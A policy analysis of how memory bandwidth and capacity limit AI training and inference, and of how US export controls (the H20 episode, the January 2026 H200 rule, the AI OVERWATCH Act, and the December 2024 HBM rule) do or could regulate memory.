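They did not test faster or slower memory on its own, but their simplified formula implies an answer. When bandwidth is the constraint and the weights are in HBM, the largest efficient run is proportional to:

(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (chip speed)⁴

Halving memory bandwidth would cut the limit to a quarter, or about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, still a hundred times the largest known run at the time. Halving network bandwidth would cut it to a sixteenth. The limit for the H100 is slightly lower than for its predecessor, the A100, because the H100 is about three times as fast but has only twice the memory and network bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same imbalance over a longer period, so newer chips could reach the limit sooner unless their networks improve faster than their memory has.

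With a fast enough network, a developer could split the model across so many chips that each chip's share of the weights fits in the SRAM on the processor, and HBM bandwidth would then hardly matter.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and most other findings suggest higher limits. The batch size matters most, because the limit rises with its square. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of the training of its 405-billion-weight model, four times the 4 million in the simplified formula. Epoch AI calculated that a newer estimate of how batches can grow raises the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size rises with the amount of training data.

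Longer runs would also help. Epoch AI found that frontier training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and expects them to stop growing at around nine months. Under the simplified formula, a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one. Developers can also reduce communication. With DiLoCo, the method studied in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally.

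Some proposals to restrict training target the network instead of memory because the network matters so much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips to about 1 megabit per second. In its example, inference needs about two-thirds of that, while training across the groups needs about a hundred times as much. Loading a large Llama model over such a connection would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods at full speed.

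### Why reinforcement learning is different

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error. Developers use it to teach models to reason through mathematics problems, write software and use tools. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cycle. The model writes several attempts, known as rollouts, at each task. A checker scores them, for example by running the code. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely, and the updated model writes the next set.

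With GRPO, the most widely used method, the model typically makes 8 to 16 attempts per task, and the optimiser compares each score with the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as long.

The update resembles pre-training, because by then the text exists. Writing the attempts is decode, so memory usually limits its speed.

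Several teams have measured how long this takes. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for three workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) covers 8-billion-weight models trained on mathematics with 32 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. *History Rhymes* (2025) covers mathematics and coding models. Gholipour and colleagues replayed records of real user requests.

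| Source | Workload | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens per attempt | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% |
| Iso and colleagues | Model that could already reason | 72% |
| Iso and colleagues | Model with no earlier reasoning training | 66% |
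| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers | 49% |

Much of the variation comes from the length of the attempts. In *History Rhymes*, the share exceeded 95% when attempts could run to 32,000 tokens or more. *EfficientRollout* (2026) and *SortedRL* (2026) both report about 70%.

Not all of this time is spent reading memory. Models that use tools must wait for the tools to respond, and in many systems the update cannot start until the longest attempt is finished. Qin and colleagues found that the last few attempts could take up nearly half of the generation time. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation time. Memory bandwidth still affects how long the last attempts take, because a chip with only a few attempts left spends most of each step reading weights.

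*KV4-RL* (2026) gives more direct evidence that memory is the constraint. Storing the KV cache in 4 bits instead of 16 while training an 8-billion-weight model cut generation from 54.1% to 37.4% of the total time. The time for updates hardly changed, so those shares imply that generation took about half as long as before.

Iso and colleagues made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast with speculative decoding, which uses spare arithmetic to read the weights less often. But the spare arithmetic was limited. When the small model guessed seven tokens ahead instead of three, the model that could already reason generated more slowly than it did without guessing.

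Memory capacity is a problem too. Qin and colleagues describe attempts whose caches start at a few hundred megabytes and grow to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the system drops some of these caches and has to recompute them later. *NgramRL* (2026) points out that if the same chips also do the updates, the caches take up memory that the gradients and the optimiser's data also need.

Many developers now use separate chips for generation and updates and run both at once. The share of time spent on generation then understates the hardware it needs, so the number of chips is a better measure. For the 32-billion-weight version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, the developers used 20 servers of H100s to generate attempts and eight to update the weights. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which the company used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300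 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on its 501-billion-weight model. The model generated more than 100 million attempts in that time.

Splitting the work this way makes chips like the H20 useful for training as well as inference. A developer with few fast processors could reserve them for updates and generate the attempts on H20s.

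## Choosing which memory quantity to limit

The H20 made memory an issue for US export controls. It suits decode and the generation stage of reinforcement learning, yet Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence for about a year because the rules were based only on arithmetic and chip area. A rule that also covers memory must specify which memory quantity to limit, and that choice determines which products the rule covers and who can check them.

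### How the H20 stayed below the 2023 thresholds

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about half the main threshold of 4,800. The October 2023 rule also has two lower thresholds that use performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2. Nvidia set the H20's TPP 32 points below 2,400. The chip uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit.

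Memory had no effect on either score. Nvidia could give the H20 more bandwidth than the H100 and still sell it without a licence.

Chinese customers bought large numbers of H20s. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. Those sales were already ending, because US officials had told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. NVIDIA said in a securities filing that the requirement covered the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips and devices. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China.

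Memory bandwidth was therefore an explicit ground for the restriction, but the filing used one product as the yardstick and gave no figure in GB/s or formula for the "combination". The government also restricted AMD's MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, $1 billion less than it had first expected.

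The policy changed again within months, when the Trump administration signalled in July that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reports.

### Should the United States have sold the H20?

Supporters of a ban can point to the H20's speed at decode, the phase to which DeepSeek gave most of its machines. Since December 2024 the United States has restricted exports of separate HBM stacks to China, but the H20 weakened that control because each chip carried 96 GB of third-generation HBM into the country. HBM is also scarce, so memory used in chips for China is unavailable for American customers' chips.

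On the other side, the H20's slow arithmetic makes it a poor choice for pre-training, so it helps Chinese companies run models more than build new ones from scratch. The sales also bring in money. According to Lawfare, under the policy the administration later adopted for the H200, American chipmakers regain sales and the Treasury collects a 25% tariff on chips bound for China, although critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal. Another argument is that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, giving them revenue and experience. DeepSeek's inference software already runs on Huawei chips.

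Much of the disagreement is about whether access to American chips would make China put less effort into developing its own. A Senate bill of April 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to answer this question.

The argument about Chinese substitutes is weaker for memory than for processors. Huawei already makes processors with more computing speed than the H20, but those processors need HBM, and China's own supply was at least a generation behind. A ban on the H20 therefore withheld memory that Chinese companies could not yet replace. The ban's advantage shrinks as CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, catches up.

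### Four ways to measure memory

A government could limit the bandwidth of each chip, the bandwidth density of each stack, the memory capacity of a whole cluster, or the number of stacks that manufacturers produce or ship.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | What it misses | Effect of new products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per chip | How fast one chip can decode | A laboratory with a sample chip | Number of chips, capacity, SRAM | Nvidia's bandwidth doubles about every 3.3 years |
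| Bandwidth density of a stack | How advanced a stack is | The manufacturer, or a laboratory that can run a bare stack | Number of stacks, capacity | Bandwidth per stack rose eightfold from HBM2 to HBM4 |
| Capacity per cluster | How many weights and user caches fit | An inspector on site | Speed, and memory at other sites | Newer models can serve more users in the same memory |
| Number of stacks | Total supply | Memory makers and packaging plants | Speed and size of each stack | An HBM4 stack has 2.5 times the bandwidth of an HBM3 stack |

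Bandwidth per chip is the memory quantity most closely tied to decode speed. Manufacturers publish the figure, and a laboratory can test it by timing a program that only reads data.

A buyer can get around a per-chip limit by buying more of the slower chips. Two chips with 3 TB/s each can read a model as fast as one chip with 6 TB/s, apart from the time they spend exchanging results. The limit therefore raises buyers' costs without capping their total bandwidth. If it counts only DRAM, it also misses chips such as Groq's LPX, which keep their data in SRAM and would score close to zero however quickly they decode.

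A low limit on each chip soon covers ordinary products too. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025, has 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth, above the 1,400 GB/s threshold in several recent bills. A rule at that level needs an exemption for chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centres, which requires someone to judge each chip's intended use.

Bandwidth density can be used to regulate a stack before it is attached to a processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, chose this measure for its December 2024 rule on HBM. Because it divides bandwidth by area, a manufacturer can't get under the limit by replacing one stack with two half-size stacks that each have half the bandwidth. But a density limit does not cap the total quantity of memory. It also does not account for capacity. When JEDEC revised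 the HBM2 standard, the maximum capacity of a stack tripled from 8 to 24 GB, while its bandwidth rose by 20%.

Memory capacity per cluster more closely reflects what an operator can do with a data centre. Ten thousand H200s have 1,410 TB of HBM, and from that total one can calculate how many model copies the cluster can hold and how many users it can serve. But a useful capacity limit on training is hard to set. The weights, gradients and optimiser data of Meta's 405-billion-weight model fit on 81 H100s, so a cap low enough to block that training run would affect many small companies and universities.

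A capacity cap would have more effect on inference, but software improvements weaken it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of the cache per token that the previous Flash model did, so four times as much user text fits in the same space. The cap would also need a definition of a cluster, since an operator might split the chips between two buildings. It would have to specify which memory counts, because a terabyte of LPDDR, the type used in phones, holds as much as a terabyte of HBM but delivers data far more slowly.

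A government could track the supply of HBM by counting stacks. There are only three large HBM makers, so their records would give a nearly complete count. The government could check that count against shipments from packaging plants. An H200 carries six stacks, so a plant that receives 600,000 stacks for H200s should ship about 100,000 chips, less the defective ones. But a stack count becomes outdated with each generation of HBM. One million HBM3 stacks have a combined bandwidth of about 0.8 million TB/s, while one million HBM4 stacks have about 2 million TB/s. Counting gigabytes or GB/s would correct for this, but would require the specifications of every batch. None of these counts would show who ends up using the memory.

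The best unit therefore depends on where a government can intervene. Density suits trade in separate stacks, and bandwidth per chip suits trade in finished chips. Both also need a limit on volume, because otherwise a buyer can make up for weaker parts by buying more of them. A threshold that triggers a duty to report needs more frequent updates than a cap on the chips a rival may buy, because new products push more and more companies over the reporting threshold, while leaving the cap unchanged holds the rival to an ageing generation.

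### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the new licensing terms on 15 January. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the change a notable recalibration, which loosened restrictions on chips just below the American frontier.

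Exporters still need a licence for each sale. Before January, BIS reviewed applications for these chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Total DRAM bandwidth (must be below 6,500 GB/s) | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
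| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | about 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Hypothetical H200 with faster memory | 15,832 | about 7,200 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. The MI325X is 1% below the TPP limit and 8% below the bandwidth limit, so the thresholds leave little room above the two chips that BIS names as examples.

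The hypothetical chip shows the effect of joining the two limits with "and." The H200's six stacks supply 800 GB/s each. If Nvidia replaced them with HBM3E running at about 1,200 GB/s each, the TPP would not change, but the chip would exceed the bandwidth limit and lose access to case-by-case review. It would also be ineligible because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

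A future chip with four HBM4 stacks would exceed the limit however slow its processor was. At the HBM4 standard's speed, four stacks provide about 8,200 GB/s, while three provide about 6,100 GB/s.

BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between a chip and all its DRAM, including HBM in the same package and GDDR outside it, so a designer can't lower the figure by moving memory out of the package. However, bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its external links can count as interconnect bandwidth, which exporters have to report but which has no limit. This exception might cover the pooled-memory design that Li and colleagues simulated, in which several chips share a large store of LPDDR. The gap has little practical effect while only chips already on sale in January 2026 qualify.

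Exporters also report memory capacity, and it too has no maximum. The MI325X has 256 GB, compared with 141 GB on the H200, so it can hold much larger models or many more users' caches.

The bandwidth limit also applies only to chips that already need a licence under the arithmetic thresholds, so it would not bring a new H20 under control. A chip with the H20's processor and twice its memory bandwidth would still be below the 2023 thresholds, and Nvidia would need a licence for it only because of the separate notice it received in April 2025.

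### Laboratory tests, the volume cap and the certifications

An independent laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. It can test a sample of the chips, chosen by the laboratory and not the exporter. It checks that TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package do not exceed the figures in the licence application. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

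The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. Companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo may not control it. It may not hold a stake in the exporter, the customer or anyone else in the transaction, or profit from the export beyond its testing fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. If it does, exporters using that laboratory lose case-by-case review until they find another.

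These checks suit bandwidth and capacity, which are physical properties a laboratory can measure quickly. They would be harder if a manufacturer had used software to slow a chip's memory so that it would pass. The laboratory would then have to show that the customer could not restore the original speed, and the rule does not specify how to do that.

Testing in the United States also affects the route chips take. Only exports from the United States are eligible for case-by-case review. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first.

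The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the chip's commercial launch to the application date. The rule's introduction measures the cap in units, while the regulation itself measures it in total TPP. Both measures give the same result for a single chip model because every unit has the same TPP.

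Neither version of the cap counts memory. If a company had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China, with a total of 70.5 million GB of memory. For a million H100s, the cap would also be 500,000 chips with the same total TPP, but they would have only 40 million GB. The memory limit applies to each chip, while the cap limits total shipments by TPP or number of chips. The cap also depends on American demand, because it rises as US customers buy more of a chip and stops rising when they move on to newer ones.

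The remaining conditions rely largely on what the exporter and its customer declare. The exporter has to certify that:

- sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from chips for US users;
- the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons;
- the customer screens the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries, or with parent companies there;
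- a customer that rents out computing power will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

The exporter also has to describe the physical security of the site. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says earlier licence applications included only some of this information. BIS plans to check the certifications routinely but has not specified how. A laboratory can measure a chip's bandwidth before export, but checking who uses the chip afterwards requires continuing access to a data centre in China or to its records.

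The condition on US supply also involves memory. Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that on the day the rule took effect, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the DRAM shortage an "immediate challenge" for H200 licences in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. If a company lacks the memory to fill its American orders on time, it can't truthfully certify that exports cause no delay. In a shortage, this condition could hold back more exports than the 50% cap does.

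### Memory thresholds in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed a memory threshold before BIS adopted its own. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers priority over customers in China. A chip counted as advanced if it met any one of several criteria, which, according to Tom's Hardware, included a TPP of 2,400, a performance density above 3.2 and a DRAM bandwidth above 1.4 TB/s. The H20 is below the first two thresholds but has almost three times the bandwidth threshold, so the memory criterion would have covered it. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would also have made it US policy to deny licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Senate passed the measure, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final defence bill omitted it.

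Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a successor bill with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators on 30 April 2026. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), separates "covered" chips, which need a licence, from "restricted" chips, which the Commerce Department may not license for China.

A data-centre chip is covered if it exceeds one of the TPP thresholds from 2023. It is also covered if it has at least:

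- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth;
- 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth; or
- 1,700 GB/s of the two added together.

These figures are more precise than the April 2025 notice, and they cover the H20 based on memory alone. The combined figure also makes it harder to avoid control by shifting memory from direct connections to external links. Before approving a licence for a covered chip, the department would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce Americans' supply of chips or main chip components, and the bill lists high-bandwidth memory among those components.

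As introduced, the bill would close the H20 gap for licensing but not for the outright ban on restricted chips, which has no memory threshold. The ban applies to chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, to chips with very high performance density, and to chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed the 2023 thresholds. If Nvidia kept the H20's processor and added eight HBM4 stacks, the chip would have a bandwidth of about 16,000 GB/s, more than three times the H200's, but its TPP would still be 2,368 and its performance density 2.9. It would need a licence, which the department would be free to grant once a temporary freeze on all licences had ended.

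An amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June contains the same three bandwidth figures. In July the bill became part of the Senate's annual defence bill, with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the measure as writing the January rule into law, but the April text adopted the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 and not its bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s.

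On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the final defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress had not yet voted on the package, and its text was still unpublished on 4 December, so it was unclear whether the 1,400 GB/s threshold had survived the negotiations. BIS was still reviewing H200 applications case by case under the January rule, although Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

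## Drafting a memory control: the US rule of December 2024

A limit on finished chips does not stop a buyer that makes its own processors and needs only the memory. Huawei, for example, designed its own Ascend AI processors and got most of their HBM from Samsung. US controls of 2022 and 2023 covered AI processors and chipmaking equipment but placed no China-wide restriction on HBM, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

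The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added that restriction in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS collected public comments.

### Why BIS controlled memory

BIS argued that a faster processor cannot run at full speed unless memory capacity and bandwidth increase similarly. It also pointed out that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so a control on HBM would slow China's efforts to produce such chips at home. Its underlying concern was that China might use advanced AI for purposes such as military intelligence, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

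BIS treated HBM mainly as a component that Chinese chipmakers relied on imports for, so the control applies to HBM stacks on their own and generally stops applying once a manufacturer has packaged them with a processor.

### Defining the controlled item

The US control list gives each type of product a code. BIS put HBM under 3A090, the code for AI processors, as a new item, 3A090.c. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

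memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimetres

BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack because chip designers could otherwise switch to more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. For example, a limit of 500 GB/s per stack would require a licence for an HBM3 stack with 819 GB/s but not for two half-size stacks with 410 GB/s each.

Bandwidth density also separates HBM from other fast memory. Micron lists 410 GB/s for one stack of HBM2E, a faster version of HBM2, and 64 GB/s for a GDDR6 graphics memory chip. The HBM2E stack exceeds the threshold if its area is less than 205 square millimetres, while the GDDR6 chip would have to be smaller than 32 square millimetres.

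The definition includes DRAM that does not follow JEDEC's standards for HBM, as long as it exceeds the density threshold. Manufacturers sometimes move ahead of the standard. Shilov (2023) reported in *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* that Micron had announced stacks running at 9.2 gigabits per second per connection when JEDEC had not yet approved anything faster than 6.4. A control limited to JEDEC-standard HBM might have missed those stacks.

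BIS also had to address the base die, because an exporter might argue that a stack with logic circuits at the bottom is a processor. A stack remains subject to export controls if that logic only manages the memory and its connections.

The rule looks easier to exploit when a stack is inside a package, because the exporter then divides the bandwidth by the area of the package, not of the stack. An HBM3 stack in a package 21 millimetres square would have a density of about 1.9, which is below the threshold. A buyer would have to take the stack out of the package to place it beside a processor, and removing it might damage it. A drafter could avoid the problem by always using the area of the stack.

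### The density of HBM2 and HBM3

The calculation needs a bandwidth and an area. Shilov gives 819 GB/s for an HBM3 stack and reports that SK Hynix builds its stacks from 16-gigabit dies. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre.

1. The area of a die is 16 ÷ 0.16 = 100 square millimetres.
2. The density of the stack is 819 ÷ 100 = about 8.2 GB/s per square millimetre.

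The finished stack may be slightly larger than its memory dies, but even if it were 20% larger, its density would be 6.8, more than three times the threshold.

HBM2 is much closer to the threshold. Its first version has a bandwidth of 256 GB/s, so its bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre only if the stack is smaller than 128 square millimetres. BIS states that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. The table uses the HBM3 stack area, 100 square millimetres, for every generation.

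| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Density at 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2, first version | 256 GB/s | 2.6 |
| HBM2, revised | 307 GB/s | 3.1 |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 4.6 |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 8.2 |
| Micron's faster HBM3 | 1,200 GB/s | 12 |

A second threshold, 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, determines which stacks can qualify for an exception to the licence requirement. Officials told CSIS that they meant to keep HBM2 available to China under strict checks, but not later generations. The published rule requires a licence above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, although CSIS describes 3.3 as the point where country-wide control begins.

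Whether all HBM2 falls below 3.3 depends on the stack's exact area. The first version falls below it if the stack is larger than about 78 square millimetres. The revised version's stack has to be larger than 93 square millimetres, so a fairly small difference in area could decide whether it qualifies.

The thresholds should not need frequent updates, because new stacks exceed them by a growing margin. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E* gives a projected bandwidth of about 3,000 GB/s per stack for HBM4E, a planned successor to HBM4. BIS would have to revisit the lower threshold only if ordinary memory came close to it.

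### Reaching stacks made in South Korea

Two of the three large HBM makers are South Korean, so a control on American exports alone would have achieved little. The United States claims authority over their stacks through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that a company makes abroad with certain American technology or software, or with equipment based on American technology. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with American equipment. Samsung therefore needs a US licence to ship a controlled stack from South Korea to China, even if the stack never enters the United States.

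BIS could control foreign-made HBM through the existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing products. The law firm Covington explains that adding HBM to 3A090 brought foreign-made stacks within that rule's scope.

Exporters need a licence to send stacks to Macau or any country in "Country Group D:5", a list of 24 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS then reviews the application according to who will receive the stacks:

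- If neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places, BIS presumes approval. A European company's plant in China would qualify.
- For all other recipients, BIS presumes denial.

Companies from the listed places cannot avoid the control by taking delivery elsewhere. A shipment to Huawei's subsidiary in Vietnam needs a licence, for example, while one to a Vietnamese-owned company generally does not. The memory control is narrower than the control on AI processors, which requires licences for many more countries.

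### Memory already joined to a processor

The control does not cover a package that contains both HBM and a processor if the package's "dominant function" is processing. BIS argued that its existing controls on finished chips were sufficient for the memory inside them.

Those controls depend on TPP and performance density, so a chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, however much memory it has. The table applies the December 2024 thresholds to three chips and a separate HBM stack.

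| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Controlled under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM3 stack | none | 819 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | No |
| Hypothetical slow chip with eight HBM3 stacks | 1,592 | 6,550 GB/s | No |

The rule requires a licence for a single stack but not for eight stacks attached to a slow processor. The hypothetical chip could still be useful, even though it performs only 199 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a tenth of the H100's speed. With a single user and the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, it would take 10.7 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and 0.7 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It could produce up to 94 tokens per second, compared with 48 on an H100.

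If each stack held 16 GB, the chip would have room for 43 users with 8,192-token texts. Arithmetic would then become the limit, at about 1,200 tokens per second in total, compared with about 300 on the H100. The slow chip would take almost six seconds to prefill an 8,192-token prompt, but an operator could give that work to other chips.

BIS's argument is stronger if the aim is to keep HBM from Chinese chipmakers. Huawei can't use a stack in its own processor while it is attached to another company's processor. The exclusion then fails only if someone can remove the memory intact, and companies reportedly began to exploit this around the time the rule took effect.

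The argument fails if the aim is also to limit how much AI China can run, because HBM could still enter China in H20 chips without a licence until April 2025.

The exclusion also means that loosening the controls on finished chips loosens the control on the memory inside them. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company might obtain six stacks inside an H200, but an application to buy the same stacks separately would face a presumption of denial.

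The rule has no numerical test for "dominant function", so an exporter has to judge whether a package with a very simple processor and a large amount of HBM is mainly a processor or mainly memory. A drafter could require a minimum amount of computing speed for each GB/s of bandwidth, which would exclude simple processors that serve only as carriers for memory. But this minimum could also catch legitimate chips designed for decode. With a limit on the whole package's memory bandwidth, like the 1,400 GB/s proposed in Congress, exporters would not have to decide which function is dominant.

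### License Exception HBM

A licence exception lets a company export without applying for a licence if it meets set conditions. License Exception HBM applies to stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. It suits a company that needs older HBM for a product outside the AI controls and wants a plant in China to package it.

The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries that includes South Korea, and its ultimate parent may not be in Macau or a D:5 country. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging plant. Distributors and most other intermediaries may not take part, although the plant may hire a firm for freight or customs. If the plant is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, it may not also produce advanced chips.

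What happens next depends on who owns the packaging plant.

An American or allied plant must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. The finished product must stay below the thresholds for AI chips unless a separate temporary licence permits the work.

Other plants, including Chinese-owned ones, have to return the finished products to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it sent. The exporter may forward the products to the designer only after this check. These products too have to stay below the thresholds for AI chips.

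If the two numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it releases the products or ships more stacks to that plant or designer. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The report covers the shipping date, the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved, the end use, and the steps taken to resolve the discrepancy.

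Suppose an exporter sends 100,000 stacks to a plant that puts four in each chip. If 24,800 chips come back, they contain 99,200 stacks, and the missing 0.8% is within the tolerance. If 24,700 come back, 1.2% of the stacks are missing and the exporter has to find out why.

The exporter must confirm that the number of returned stacks "matches" the number sent, but a duty to investigate arises only when the discrepancy exceeds 1%. A plant that diverted 0.9% of every shipment would not trigger that duty, though the exporter would have trouble honestly confirming that the numbers matched.

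Packaging losses complicate the count further. In its estimate of Chinese AI chip production, AI Frontiers assumes that only 70% of packaged chips work. Yields for older products may be much higher, but a loss above 1% would trigger an investigation unless the plant also returned its defective chips. A drafter could require the return of all scrap so that the exporter could tell broken stacks from missing ones.

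The count also applies only to the second kind of plant. For American and allied plants, BIS relies on the written confirmation, which the companies must keep and provide on request. BIS expected about ten discrepancy reports a year.

### Controlling the equipment that makes HBM

A control on stacks loses its effect if the buyer can import the machines to make them. BIS therefore also controlled equipment for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections inside a stack. To make these connections, a manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. It then grinds down the back of the wafer and etches away a little more silicon to expose the ends of the connections.

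The rule covers machines for both etching steps. A machine for the first step needs a licence for China if it is designed for this work and meets all of these criteria:

- it removes more than 7 micrometres of silicon per minute;
- the depth of the holes varies by no more than 2% across the wafer;
- it can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

BIS intended the depth-to-width ratio to separate advanced packaging from older processes that also use such connections. The other two criteria matter for mass production, which needs speed and few defects. For the second etching step, BIS controls machines that can detect when they have reached the metal and can compensate for uneven wafer thickness.

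This entry covers only machines that meet every criterion, so a manufacturer could stay outside it by missing just one. For example, a machine that etches 6 micrometres per minute, just below the threshold speed, would take a little over eight minutes to etch a hole 50 micrometres deep, compared with about seven minutes at the threshold. The slower machine would produce less but could still be useful for HBM.

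BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for equipment. It applies even to a foreign machine that merely contains a chip made with American equipment, as nearly every machine does in practice. But it exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea is not on the list, and CSIS reports that officials saw the exemption as an incentive for the country to adopt similar controls.

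The equipment list also reflects how manufacturers built HBM in 2024. AI Frontiers points out that it omits machines for hybrid bonding, which makes the stack thinner by joining dies directly. Future generations of HBM will probably depend on it.

BIS also changed its definition of an advanced DRAM chip. US companies need a licence to supply many goods to a Chinese factory they know produces advanced chips. The earlier definition covered chips with circuit features spaced 18 nanometres apart or less. Manufacturers could avoid this definition by using more compact memory cells or by stacking dies, and it did not cover HBM. The December 2024 definition covers DRAM with either a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a storage density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

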